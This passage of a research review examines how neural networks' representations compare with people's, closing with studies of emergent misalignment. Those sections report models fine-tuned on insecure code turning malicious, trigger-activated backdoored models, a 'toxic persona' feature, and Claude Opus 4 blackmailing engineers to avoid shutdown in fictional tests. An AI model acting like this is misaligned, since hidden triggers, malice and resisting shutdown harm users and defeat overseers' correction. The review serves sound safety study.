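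To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplets: objects from three broadly different categories, objects from one category that required fine distinctions, and two members of a category with an outsider. The table shows how often the networks agreed with people's most common answer. The human column shows how often one person agreed with the most common answer of the others.

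| Triplets | People | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine distinctions | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two of a kind and an outsider | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Before retraining, one classifier scored 36.1% on the broad categories, barely above the one-in-three chance level, but ordinary classifiers were excellent at spotting an outsider. This makes sense because a classifier learns to tell its labels apart but isn't trained on the fact that a dog has more in common with a fish than with a truck. One network, for example, represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. After retraining, it placed lizards near other animals.

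The retrained networks seem to score higher than people on the broad categories, but this doesn't make them more humanlike than a real person. A network that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%, while a typical person has idiosyncrasies that lower their score. The networks improved by imitating human judgments, which shows that they can learn the human arrangement, not that they arrive at it by themselves. Two versions of Gemini, Google's multimodal chatbot, did about as well as the better image networks did before retraining, or slightly better. Both scored well below the retrained networks, so training on text as well as images was not enough to match them.

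On the broad categories, the retrained networks also tended to be less certain about the triplets that took people longer to judge, a similarity that an odd-one-out score doesn't measure. The correlations between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times were about 0.5, compared with roughly 0 to 0.18 before retraining.

### Similar scores, different dimensions

A single similarity score doesn't show which properties two systems have in common. To identify these properties, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). They used the network's activations to work out which item it would choose as the odd one out in each of 20 million triplets. They then summarised its answers and people's by the same method, which produced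 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

The RSA score was 0.55. Two experts rated each dimension as visual, semantic or mixed by looking at the images that scored highest on it, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Visual dimensions reflected properties such as "round" or "green", and semantic ones reflected what a thing is or what it is for. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated among people, while the network had more visual and mixed dimensions. Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions as well as images.

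Dimensions that seemed to match often differed on closer inspection. People and VGG-16 each had a dimension related to animals, but the network's gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Photos of zoo animals behind bars may explain this, though the study doesn't test it. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to find which ones determined each choice. In many triplets, people and the network rejected the same object because of quite different dimensions.

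This is strong evidence that similar choices can come from different representations, but the task gives people time to reflect. A person asked which of three objects is the odd one out may think about what the objects are for. Mahner and colleagues accept that people might rely more on visual information when they only have to recognise an object.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, found the opposite imbalance in chatbots, which relied more on semantic dimensions than people did. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 written descriptions of the THINGS objects and Gemini Pro Vision the photographs, and collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from each. Of the 66 dimensions that summarised each model's answers, 42 of Gemini's and 31 of GPT-3.5's correlated at more than 0.4 with a human dimension. The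 chatbots lacked the human dimensions for "red", "black" and "tubular", but divided food into finer groups than people did, such as vegetables and frozen treats.

The two studies are compatible because they compare the same human data with different kinds of network. People rely on visual properties less than a classifier trained on photographs does, and more than a model trained mostly on text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The models' ratings resembled people's for properties such as emotion, but not for those that depend on the senses or movement. The way a network differs from people seems to reflect its training data.

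Du and colleagues relied on the chatbots' answers because nobody outside the companies can read the activations of GPT-3.5 or Gemini. They also tested two open models using both answers and activations. For Qwen2-VL, which takes images and text, the similarities implied by its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, but those computed from its activations correlated at only 0.42. The two sets of similarities correlated with each other at 0.38. For Llama 3.1, which takes only text, the correlations with people's similarities were close, at 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations. A chatbot's training text may include a good deal about which things people consider alike, and the chatbot can use this in an answer even if its activations are arranged differently. Its answers are therefore better evidence for the second claim, that people and networks give the same answers, than for the third.

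Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Using RSA, they found that Gemini's dimensions matched the scans about 85% as well as the dimensions from human judgments did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. When they instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain separately, Gemini's did almost as well as the human ones and GPT-3.5's did 90% as well. So the same model can look close to people or rather far from them, depending on the measure.

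### Do networks converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *MAME*). They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are both shadows of the same animal, so a network that learns enough from either kind of data might recover the same underlying structure.

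The hypothesis would give a general reason to expect people and networks to share representations, since people learn from the same world, but only if brains have converged on that structure too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that researchers can test this, because whatever brings networks closer to one another, such as size and ability, should also bring them closer to brains. Results from image networks don't support this prediction, since larger and more accurate classifiers did not arrange the THINGS objects more as people do.

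Studies of language give more support for similarity between people and networks. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models converge on a common conceptual structure that predicts people's judgments and resembles patterns of brain activity. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgments have much the same structure in vision and in language. Of the models it compared, those based on language models accounted for that structure best.

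The original evidence for the hypothesis came mainly from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a program lists the *k* other pictures that an image network places closest to it. The program makes the same kind of list from a language model's representations of the captions, then counts how many items appear on both lists. If *k* is 10 and the lists share two items, the score for that picture is 0.2. Random lists would share about 1% of their items.

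Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, show that this agreement depends on the small number of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a photograph of a spaniel may be whatever other dogs are in the collection. Among a million, all ten could be spaniels in similar poses, and the two systems' lists would match only if both systems captured much finer details. They found that agreement falls sharply as the collection grows, unless *k* grows in proportion. For a million pictures, the closest 1% would be a list of 10,000. They conclude that the two kinds of network share only a coarse structure. They also found that agreement stopped rising with the most recent language models.

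*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the measures themselves. Networks with many units can get a high CKA score even if they have nothing in common. If a network has far more units than there are items, and its activations are random, every item ends up about equally far from every other, so two such networks would have almost identical tables of distances. To correct for this, researchers shuffle the items in one system, so that a lizard in one is matched with a truck in the other, for example, and recalculate the score. Any similarity that remains can't come from the two systems representing the same items in similar ways.

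According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction removed most of the apparent convergence of larger networks on CKA and two related measures. Measures based on lists of neighbours still showed convergence. As networks get larger, their representations become more alike in which items are close to one another, but not in how close those items are. This leaves a weaker version of the hypothesis, which is mainly about networks rather than people.

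### When texture stands in for shape

The most serious objection to these measures is that two systems can arrange items alike while responding to entirely different properties. Suppose one system sorts objects only by their surface and another only by their shape, and both are shown a balloon, a light bulb, a dog and a teddy bear. The balloon and the bulb are glossy and round, while the dog and the bear are furry and have four limbs. Each system therefore assigns distance 0 to each of these two pairs and distance 1 to every other pair, so the correlation between their distance tables is 1.

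The experimenter then replaces the bulb and the bear with a china dog and a tennis ball. The surface system groups the china dog with the balloon and the tennis ball with the real dog. The shape system does the reverse. The correlation drops to −0.5, although neither system has changed. This example extends one by Dujmović and colleagues about glossy balloons and light bulbs. They call the misleadingly high score a mimic effect and the change in score from one set of items to another a modulation effect.

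They also produced both effects in real networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary small photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. They chose nearby pixel positions for categories that the ordinary network represented as similar. As in the group's earlier pixel experiment, the second copy relied on the pixel alone. Yet when the test images contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two copies was nearly as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixels' positions were unrelated to the similarities between categories.

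A similar manipulation worked with brain recordings. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. The two networks would seem equally good models of a monkey's vision to a researcher who saw only the scores.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories can produce the same effect, even though the researchers had to place the pixels and patches carefully to create it. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane or a ship. A system that uses only one of these properties may therefore arrange the four categories much like a system that uses another.

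In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of image sets that neuroscientists have used for influential comparisons. In one set of six categories, faces share colour and texture as well as shape, and nobody varied these separately. Bowers and colleagues also criticise Brain-Score for averaging over conditions that experimenters designed to distinguish between explanations. They want researchers to change one property of the images at a time and check whether people and networks respond in the same way. By that standard, they argue, current networks explain almost none of what psychologists know about vision.

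### Replies to the objection

In a reply published with the article by Bowers and colleagues, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend neural networks as a general framework for psychology. They argue that networks can represent enough for researchers to study human representations as a whole while still attending to details such as a particular visual effect. Other commentators complained that Bowers and colleagues had disputed the leading models without offering an alternative. Both arguments give reasons to go on using networks, but neither shows that a high similarity score identifies the features that produced it.

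*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) largely accepts the diagnosis. It reports that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as they grow larger and more accurate, but it proposes changing how networks learn rather than abandoning them as models of vision.

An earlier experiment addresses the worry about confounds more directly. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks learned to report one property of an image, such as shape, while another, such as texture, was partly correlated with it. RSA scores still depended most on the reported property, even when the correlation was fairly strong, so confounded images don't always mislead RSA. However, because the correlation was imperfect, some images could reveal the difference, whereas the pixels in the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues left almost no such images.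 How misleading a real image set is depends on where it falls between these cases, which a single RSA score can't show.

RSA can also miss a similarity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to compute simple properties of their input and complicated ones, such as whether a sum is odd or even. Simple properties tend to take up more of a network's activity than complicated ones, even when both matter equally to its output. As a result, two networks that computed the same complicated property could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple ones.

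Researchers also disagree about whether a similar arrangement counts as a similar representation. Dujmović and colleagues say that most psychologists and neuroscientists take a representation to stand for something in the world, whereas a table of distances leaves out what the items are. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that standard measures can't show whether two networks share the same internal circuits or only produce the same overall output.

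These criticisms apply less to studies that identify the properties behind a score. Mahner and colleagues altered the colour, shape or background of images to test whether the dimensions that seemed to represent those properties changed as expected, and they mostly did. A score from images in which shape and texture vary independently would also be much better evidence than one from ordinary photographs. The odd-one-out results with natural objects support the claim that people and networks group many of the same things together, but they give much less support to the claim that both do so for the same reasons.

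### Does greater similarity bring human errors or robustness?

Whether a more human arrangement leads to more human errors matters to anyone trying to foresee a network's mistakes. Networks trained on images with text were among the closest to people on the odd-one-out task after the linear adjustment, and one of them, CLIP, had the highest error consistency with people in the 2021 comparison. But large and varied training data could produce both results without one causing the other. Different signs of similarity evidently don't always increase together. In their 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that networks trained on more data don't necessarily fit brain recordings better.

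The retraining study provides better evidence about robustness, because it compares the same networks before and after retraining. Retrained networks did better on all four tests in which the photographs differed systematically from those used in training. Accuracy on Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of natural adversarial examples rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the networks only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

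Some of this improvement may have come from other useful things the retrained networks learned from the teacher, a large and capable network, besides the human arrangement. These tests also measure accuracy, so they show that the retrained networks made fewer errors, but not that the remaining errors were the ones people would make. The closer match between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times is better evidence of that, but it concerns similarity judgments, not object naming.

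A high similarity score doesn't guarantee robustness. The network that relied on a single pixel scored almost as high as an ordinary one, but it failed when the pixel was removed. Similarity on ordinary photographs is also little evidence of similarity on images as strange as model metamers, which researchers don't include when they collect judgments about pictures of dogs and trucks.

Researchers could also use retraining to test whether people are better at foreseeing a network's errors when its representations are arranged more like their own. One group could predict the wrong labels the network gave before retraining, and another group the wrong labels it gave afterwards, with equally difficult photographs and equally tempting foils.

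## Do networks learn value-relevant concepts as people do?

Nearly everyone agrees that a lizard is an animal and a fern is not, so researchers can retrain a network to group lizards with dogs and check the result against people's answers. Value-relevant concepts, which people use to judge what is good, permitted or harmful, are often harder to check because people who know the same facts can still disagree. For example, a doctor who withholds a grim prognosis may seem kind to one family and dishonest to another.

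This kind of disagreement undermines the usual measures. Error consistency requires knowing which answers are wrong, and agreement with people's most common answer means little when people are split. Suppose 60% of people in one country call the doctor's silence dishonest, and 30% do in another. A network that answers "dishonest" agrees with the majority in the first country but not in the second, even though its representation is the same in both.

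Appearance is also a poorer guide to values than to objects. A picture of someone cutting a stranger with a knife may show an assault or an operation, and telling them apart requires knowing the intentions and whether the person being cut consented. A network could therefore label thousands of photographs of objects as people do and still have no concept of consent. Language models, however, learn from a vast amount of writing about right and wrong, which may teach them more about consent than photographs teach an image classifier about the objects in them.

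### Concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that an AI system can't reliably learn what people value without accounting for the concepts they use. In their example, an observer who sees someone standing in a bike lane, and assumes that the person recognises the lane, might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), an overlapping group makes the broader case, drawing on philosophy and cognitive science.

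The 2023 analysis concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the goals that would explain their behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person has goals *R*, given their actions ζ, is proportional to

P(ζ | *R*) · P(*R*).

P(*R*) is how likely those goals seemed beforehand, and P(ζ | *R*) is how likely someone with those goals would be to act this way. Programs usually calculate the second term by assuming that the person pictures the situation correctly. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's picture of the situation, *T*, together with the goals:

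P(*R*, *T* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T*) · P(*R*, *T*).

Their main example is Alice, who wants a coffee and can get one at a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. In a version with invented numbers, the bakery is on an open street one day, and Alice goes there. On two other days, in other parts of the city, the only way to the bakery is through a building that looks closed but is unlocked, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Two observers start out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer either place, and they assume that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

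The first observer takes for granted that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings. Two of her three choices then count against the bakery, and the probability that she prefers it is

(0.05² × 0.95) / (0.05² × 0.95 + 0.95² × 0.05) = 5%.

The second observer thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice doesn't know. If she doesn't, she would have had fast food on those two days whatever she preferred. Overall, her three choices have a probability of 0.4 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.571 if she prefers the bakery, and 0.4 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.048 if she prefers fast food. The second observer therefore puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at 0.571 / (0.571 + 0.048), or 92%, which is the opposite of what the first observer concluded from the same behaviour.

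Rane and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated mazes. A program that inferred only goals was confidently wrong about the preference of a traveller who had overlooked the shortcuts, while a program that also inferred what the traveller believed about the maze was right. When 100 people saw the paths, 70% identified the traveller's real preference in this difficult case, compared with 98% or 99% in three easier cases. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and at 0.76 with the first's, but each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that travellers might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can use this possibility once they know of it, but is weaker evidence of whether they would think of it themselves.

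Alice's mistake is about a fact, since she and the observers have the same concept of a locked door. The silent doctor's case is more like a disagreement about a concept. A program that watches the doctor might infer that she cares little about honesty. In fact she cares a great deal, but she counts only false statements as lies. The same mathematics could handle this case if the program included her narrower concept of lying among the possibilities. Rane and colleagues specified the possible pictures of their mazes by hand, and they accept that real situations have far too many features to specify this way.

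The successful program represented the shortcuts correctly and separately represented that the traveller might have missed them, so it did not share the traveller's picture of the maze either. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn what a community counts as an insult without feeling insulted by it. The argument establishes that a system needs to model people's concepts to learn their values, which is a weaker requirement than having those concepts itself.

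### Learning moral scores from similar actions

A system that judges the similarity of actions as people do might need less correction to learn which actions people approve of. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and the similarity of each pair. The study also used alternative sets of similarities from twenty language models.

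A simple learning program then used one of these sets to choose among the actions, and received people's moral score for each choice as a reward. It predicted the score of an untried action from the scores of similar ones. Suppose it has learned that stealing a quarter scores 10 and paying for a coffee scores 80, and it treats the two as unrelated. If refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride has a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to buying the coffee, its predicted score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24. A language model that relies mainly on the word "pay" might reverse the two similarities. The predicted score would then be 66, and the program would try the refusal as a fairly decent action.

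The program practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 turns, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. Across the language models, the program's average moral score on the new actions tended to be higher when the similarities it used were closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.63. Wynn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 when they counted only the similarities between practised and new actions, which were the most important ones according to their mathematical analysis. They also shifted the language models' similarities gradually towards people's, and the program's performance improved. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, because everything else about the program stayed the same.

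During practice, programs with more human-like similarities earned higher scores on average, but they also took slightly more actions that scored below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that these extra actions scored just under 50, and that the same programs took far fewer very bad actions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other ratings of the same actions. On new actions, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for how enjoyable an action is to 0.61 for integrity, with honesty at 0.41 and fairness at 0.35. For difficulty, however, it was −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that human-like similarities didn't help here because people differ so much in what they find difficult. If they are right, such similarities may also help least with the most disputed values.

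Each rating is the average of 20 people's answers, which hides any disagreement among them. A rating of 50 could mean that everyone found the action neutral, or that half found it admirable and half appalling. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues point out that moral judgments vary considerably between cultures and individuals, as the Moral Machine experiment had shown.

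Chatbots did well at the task without having very human-like similarity ratings. Nine chatbots chose actions directly from a written list, and most averaged less than one immoral choice in the learning phase. Among these models, the correlation between human-like similarities and moral score was only 0.10, partly because nearly all of them scored so well. GPT-4's similarity ratings were the closest to people's of all twenty models, but the correlation was still only 0.40. It appears that a model can identify what people approve of without grouping actions as they do. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the GPT models, however, because the researchers asked them how "related" two actions were but asked people how "similar" they were, and actions such as stealing a wallet and returning one are closely related without being similar.

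### Why more similarity doesn't always help

Learning might even get worse as a system becomes somewhat more like people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derive this from a thought experiment about a teacher and a student. The teacher describes a new object only by comparisons, such as "it is more like a dog than like a truck". The student represents the objects differently, and so disagrees with a share ε of these comparisons. Each answer then carries only

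*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. A student who never disagrees gets one full bit per answer. With 10% disagreement the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and with 30% about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. But a student who disagrees 90% of the time again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can learn to reverse whatever the teacher says. The relation between similarity and learning is therefore U-shaped.

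Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with people, using over 425,000 human similarity judgments. The networks most like people were best at learning new categories from a few examples, and the networks least like people did better than those in the middle. On Hendrycks and colleagues' natural adversarial examples, the five networks most like people by one measure were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the five closest to average similarity and 30.9% for the five least like people.

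The theory may not explain the second half of the U, because a student benefits from being very different only if it disagrees with more than half of the comparisons. The least human-like of the 491 networks did not necessarily disagree that often. They may have had other advantages. For example, all the networks of one design, BEiT, were very unlike people and learned well from few examples.

Similarity to people on photographs of everyday things predicted how quickly a network learned new categories of photographs, but predicted much less about how it learned handwritten digits. It probably predicts little about learning a concept such as consent. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that a system with human-like representations may reproduce or amplify people's social biases, so greater similarity isn't always morally better.

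### High correlations with people's moral ratings

Language models can give moral ratings directly, and in 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported that one model's ratings correlated highly with people's. Such results support the claim that models and people give similar answers, but a correlation across many scenarios depends mostly on the clear cases. Suppose that people rate 90 scenarios as clearly good (+4) or clearly bad (−4), in equal numbers, and are nearly undecided about ten others, rating half of them +1 and half −1. A model gives exactly the same ratings for the 90 and the opposite rating for each of the ten. The correlation is

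(90 × 16 − 10 × 1) / (90 × 16 + 10 × 1) = 0.986,

although the model is on the other side of every contested case.

A model can also give acceptable answers while keeping representations that would lead to bad ones in other contexts. Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that common training methods reduce openly objectionable output but leave racial and gender biases inside the model, which surface later in a conversation. Researchers have therefore begun to examine how models encode harm internally. Many look for a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across a model's activations, and test what happens when they add or remove it. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found a direction that influences whether a model refuses a request. That direction could represent resemblance to requests the model was trained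 to refuse, rather than harm itself, just as AlexNet's "bagel" may represent a golden ring.

### Training on insecure code

The most discussed evidence about how models group harmful things was found by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as intended, but also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that they also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared. These models behaved normally unless the trigger was present, when they gave malicious answers.

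Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Rating surprise is easier than forecasting, but these researchers study how models go wrong, and most of them evidently didn't expect these results.

Turner and colleagues then produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that these models gave misaligned answers more often than models trained on insecure code.

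### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They found the features that became more active after training on bad code or bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each of the 1,000 with the largest increases to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

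One feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect. In ordinary text it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misalignment appeared in the model's answers.

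Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many sorts of character, including villains, from its original training text. Further training on bad advice strengthens its imitation of villains, who are more likely than a helpful assistant to give such advice. Villains also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to recommend robbing banks too. After training that rewarded bad answers, some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the thoughts they wrote out before answering.

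In hindsight this seems quite human, since someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs, told Quanta Magazine that the models had grouped insecure code with things like Nazis, misogyny and murder. Experts failed to foresee the models' behaviour, even though people recognise the grouping behind it. This is the reverse of what happened with the fooling images, where people could often pick the network's label but there was little evidence that they shared its concept. The experts may have had the right concept but misunderstood how training works, if they expected training on a narrow task to have only a narrow effect.

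The resemblance to human concepts is only partial, however. Most of the ten features that best controlled misalignment have less to do with evil than with tone or genre, such as sarcastic advice, satire, fan fiction, scathing reviews and descriptions of "what not to do". A person would hardly put a murderer and a comedian in the same moral category because both give bad advice. The features also had different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which the satire feature could produce. The researchers' measure of misalignment therefore seems to combine several things that the model represents separately. People also named the features by summarizing the texts that activate them most, so a feature may respond to things its name leaves out.

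### Is there a persona at all?

Other researchers doubt that the model takes on a character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the bad behaviour spreads to questions that the model already represents as similar to its new training data. They averaged the original model's activations for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. They then used another language model to score how evil the retrained model's answers were. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the extra training.

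Those correlations are for the average scores of groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so distance predicts any single answer less well. In three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something evil. But the main finding has some independent support. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also report that a model's activations before the extra training predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards.

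Li and colleagues reason that if a model had become generally villainous, distance from the training data shouldn't affect how evil its answers are. They tested this by telling ordinary models to act evil. With a broader set of prompts, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.08 for these models, compared with −0.75 for models trained on insecure code. But the four models differed widely. Olmo's correlation was −0.66 when told to be evil and −0.65 after training, so for Olmo the test doesn't distinguish a persona from the effect of training.

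Their evidence against a single "evil direction" is stronger. The directions they extracted from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.3%. These results are inconsistent with a single concept of harm that every kind of bad training activates. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in all their misaligned models, but they studied GPT-4o with a different method, and models that share one feature can still differ in many other ways.

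The form of the training examples matters as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the meaning, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar effect, although their other results support the persona account. In four openly available models, strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and they traced these features to web pages about villains and domination. Training a model on those pages did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers with the same content did. A person could presumably learn cruelty from stories without having them rewritten as questions and answers.

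Wording that people would ignore can also change the result. Li and colleagues added a few random fragments of text to the end of eight questions and asked models that already had emergent misalignment to answer each version many times. Between versions of the same question, the average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Someone who tried only one version could easily misjudge how the model behaves. A direction fitted to the original model's activations predicted these differences moderately well, so they were not random.

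The effect is less universal than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and a broader measure of misalignment by 13.4, but found it uncommon in open models trained on insecure code. Larger models and models that started out better aligned were more susceptible. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick cure, with about 120 examples of secure code, so their test is worth repeating with answers of equal length.

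Both sides of this dispute explain the behaviour by how the model represents its training data, which leaves open whether people could have predicted it. Li and colleagues could test this by asking people to rate how similar each of their existing prompts is to the training examples, then comparing those ratings with the distances in the model's representations. If the ratings predicted the evil answers as well as the distances do, people's sense of similarity would be a usable guide to how far the effects of bad training spread.

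### Does good training spread too?

Developers want a model that has learned to behave well in some situations to behave well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier tests using fictional dilemmas, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials.

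Training older models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it, but did not improve their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, for example when a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. This cut the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the dilemmas in training were always the user's. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

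A concept should extend to new cases, so the success of the advice training is some evidence that the models learned more than a list of forbidden acts. A perfect score on one well-known test is weaker evidence, because the test covers only a few kinds of temptation.

Training on insecure code changed models' behaviour more widely than direct training on good answers to the test's dilemmas. Wang and colleagues found that training on correct health advice nearly reversed the change in a model that had learned from insecure code, which suggests that good training can have wide effects when it restores earlier behaviour. It may be harder to give a model a new and more demanding character than to bring back one it already had.

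### An analogy with adversarial images

Stanislav Fort, who works on making image classifiers robust, sees the same problem in adversarial images and in teaching values to AI. People can recognise a cat and can often tell right from wrong, but they can't write down the rule they use in either case, so developers try to convey it through examples. The machine then agrees with people on nearly every ordinary case but still fails on cases that someone deliberately searches for.

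Such failures can be both extremely rare and extremely numerous. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an image may stay the same or move one step up or down, the image has 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions, or about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰. Even if only one version in 10¹⁰⁰ fooled a classifier, about 10⁷¹⁷²⁰ versions would fool it. Nobody would find one by testing random versions, but a program that follows the network's gradient can find one in a few steps. Fort concludes that ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a system will fare against an attacker. He also compares robust training, which corrects failures as a program finds them, with safety training that teaches a chatbot to refuse particular requests, where users keep finding new wordings that get past the refusals.

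The analogy is a good argument against relying on average agreement, such as a high correlation with people's moral ratings. It is less useful as a guide to a solution. Fort assumes that human vision provides a stable standard, and he doubts that any small change to a picture of a cat could make a person see a rocket. The bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found in people's choices was small enough to be compatible with that doubt. Moral judgments don't provide a stable standard, because people who have all the facts about the silent doctor can still disagree about whether she was dishonest.

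Researchers who study perturbed images can also limit how much an image may change and assume that a change within the limit doesn't change the right answer. No such limit exists for moral situations. "She agreed to the operation" and "she never agreed to the operation" differ by one word, but the right answer should change completely. A model that ignored all small changes in wording would be robust but would have no concept of consent.

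Fort argues that researchers will have to solve the image problem on the way to aligning AI in general. But a system that reads only text doesn't need to see as people do to understand honesty and harm, since people blind from birth can understand both. Emergent misalignment also comes from the training data, not from an attack on the model's input. Training on 6,000 examples caused the model to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. A model that resisted every altered image and cleverly worded request could still go wrong in this way.
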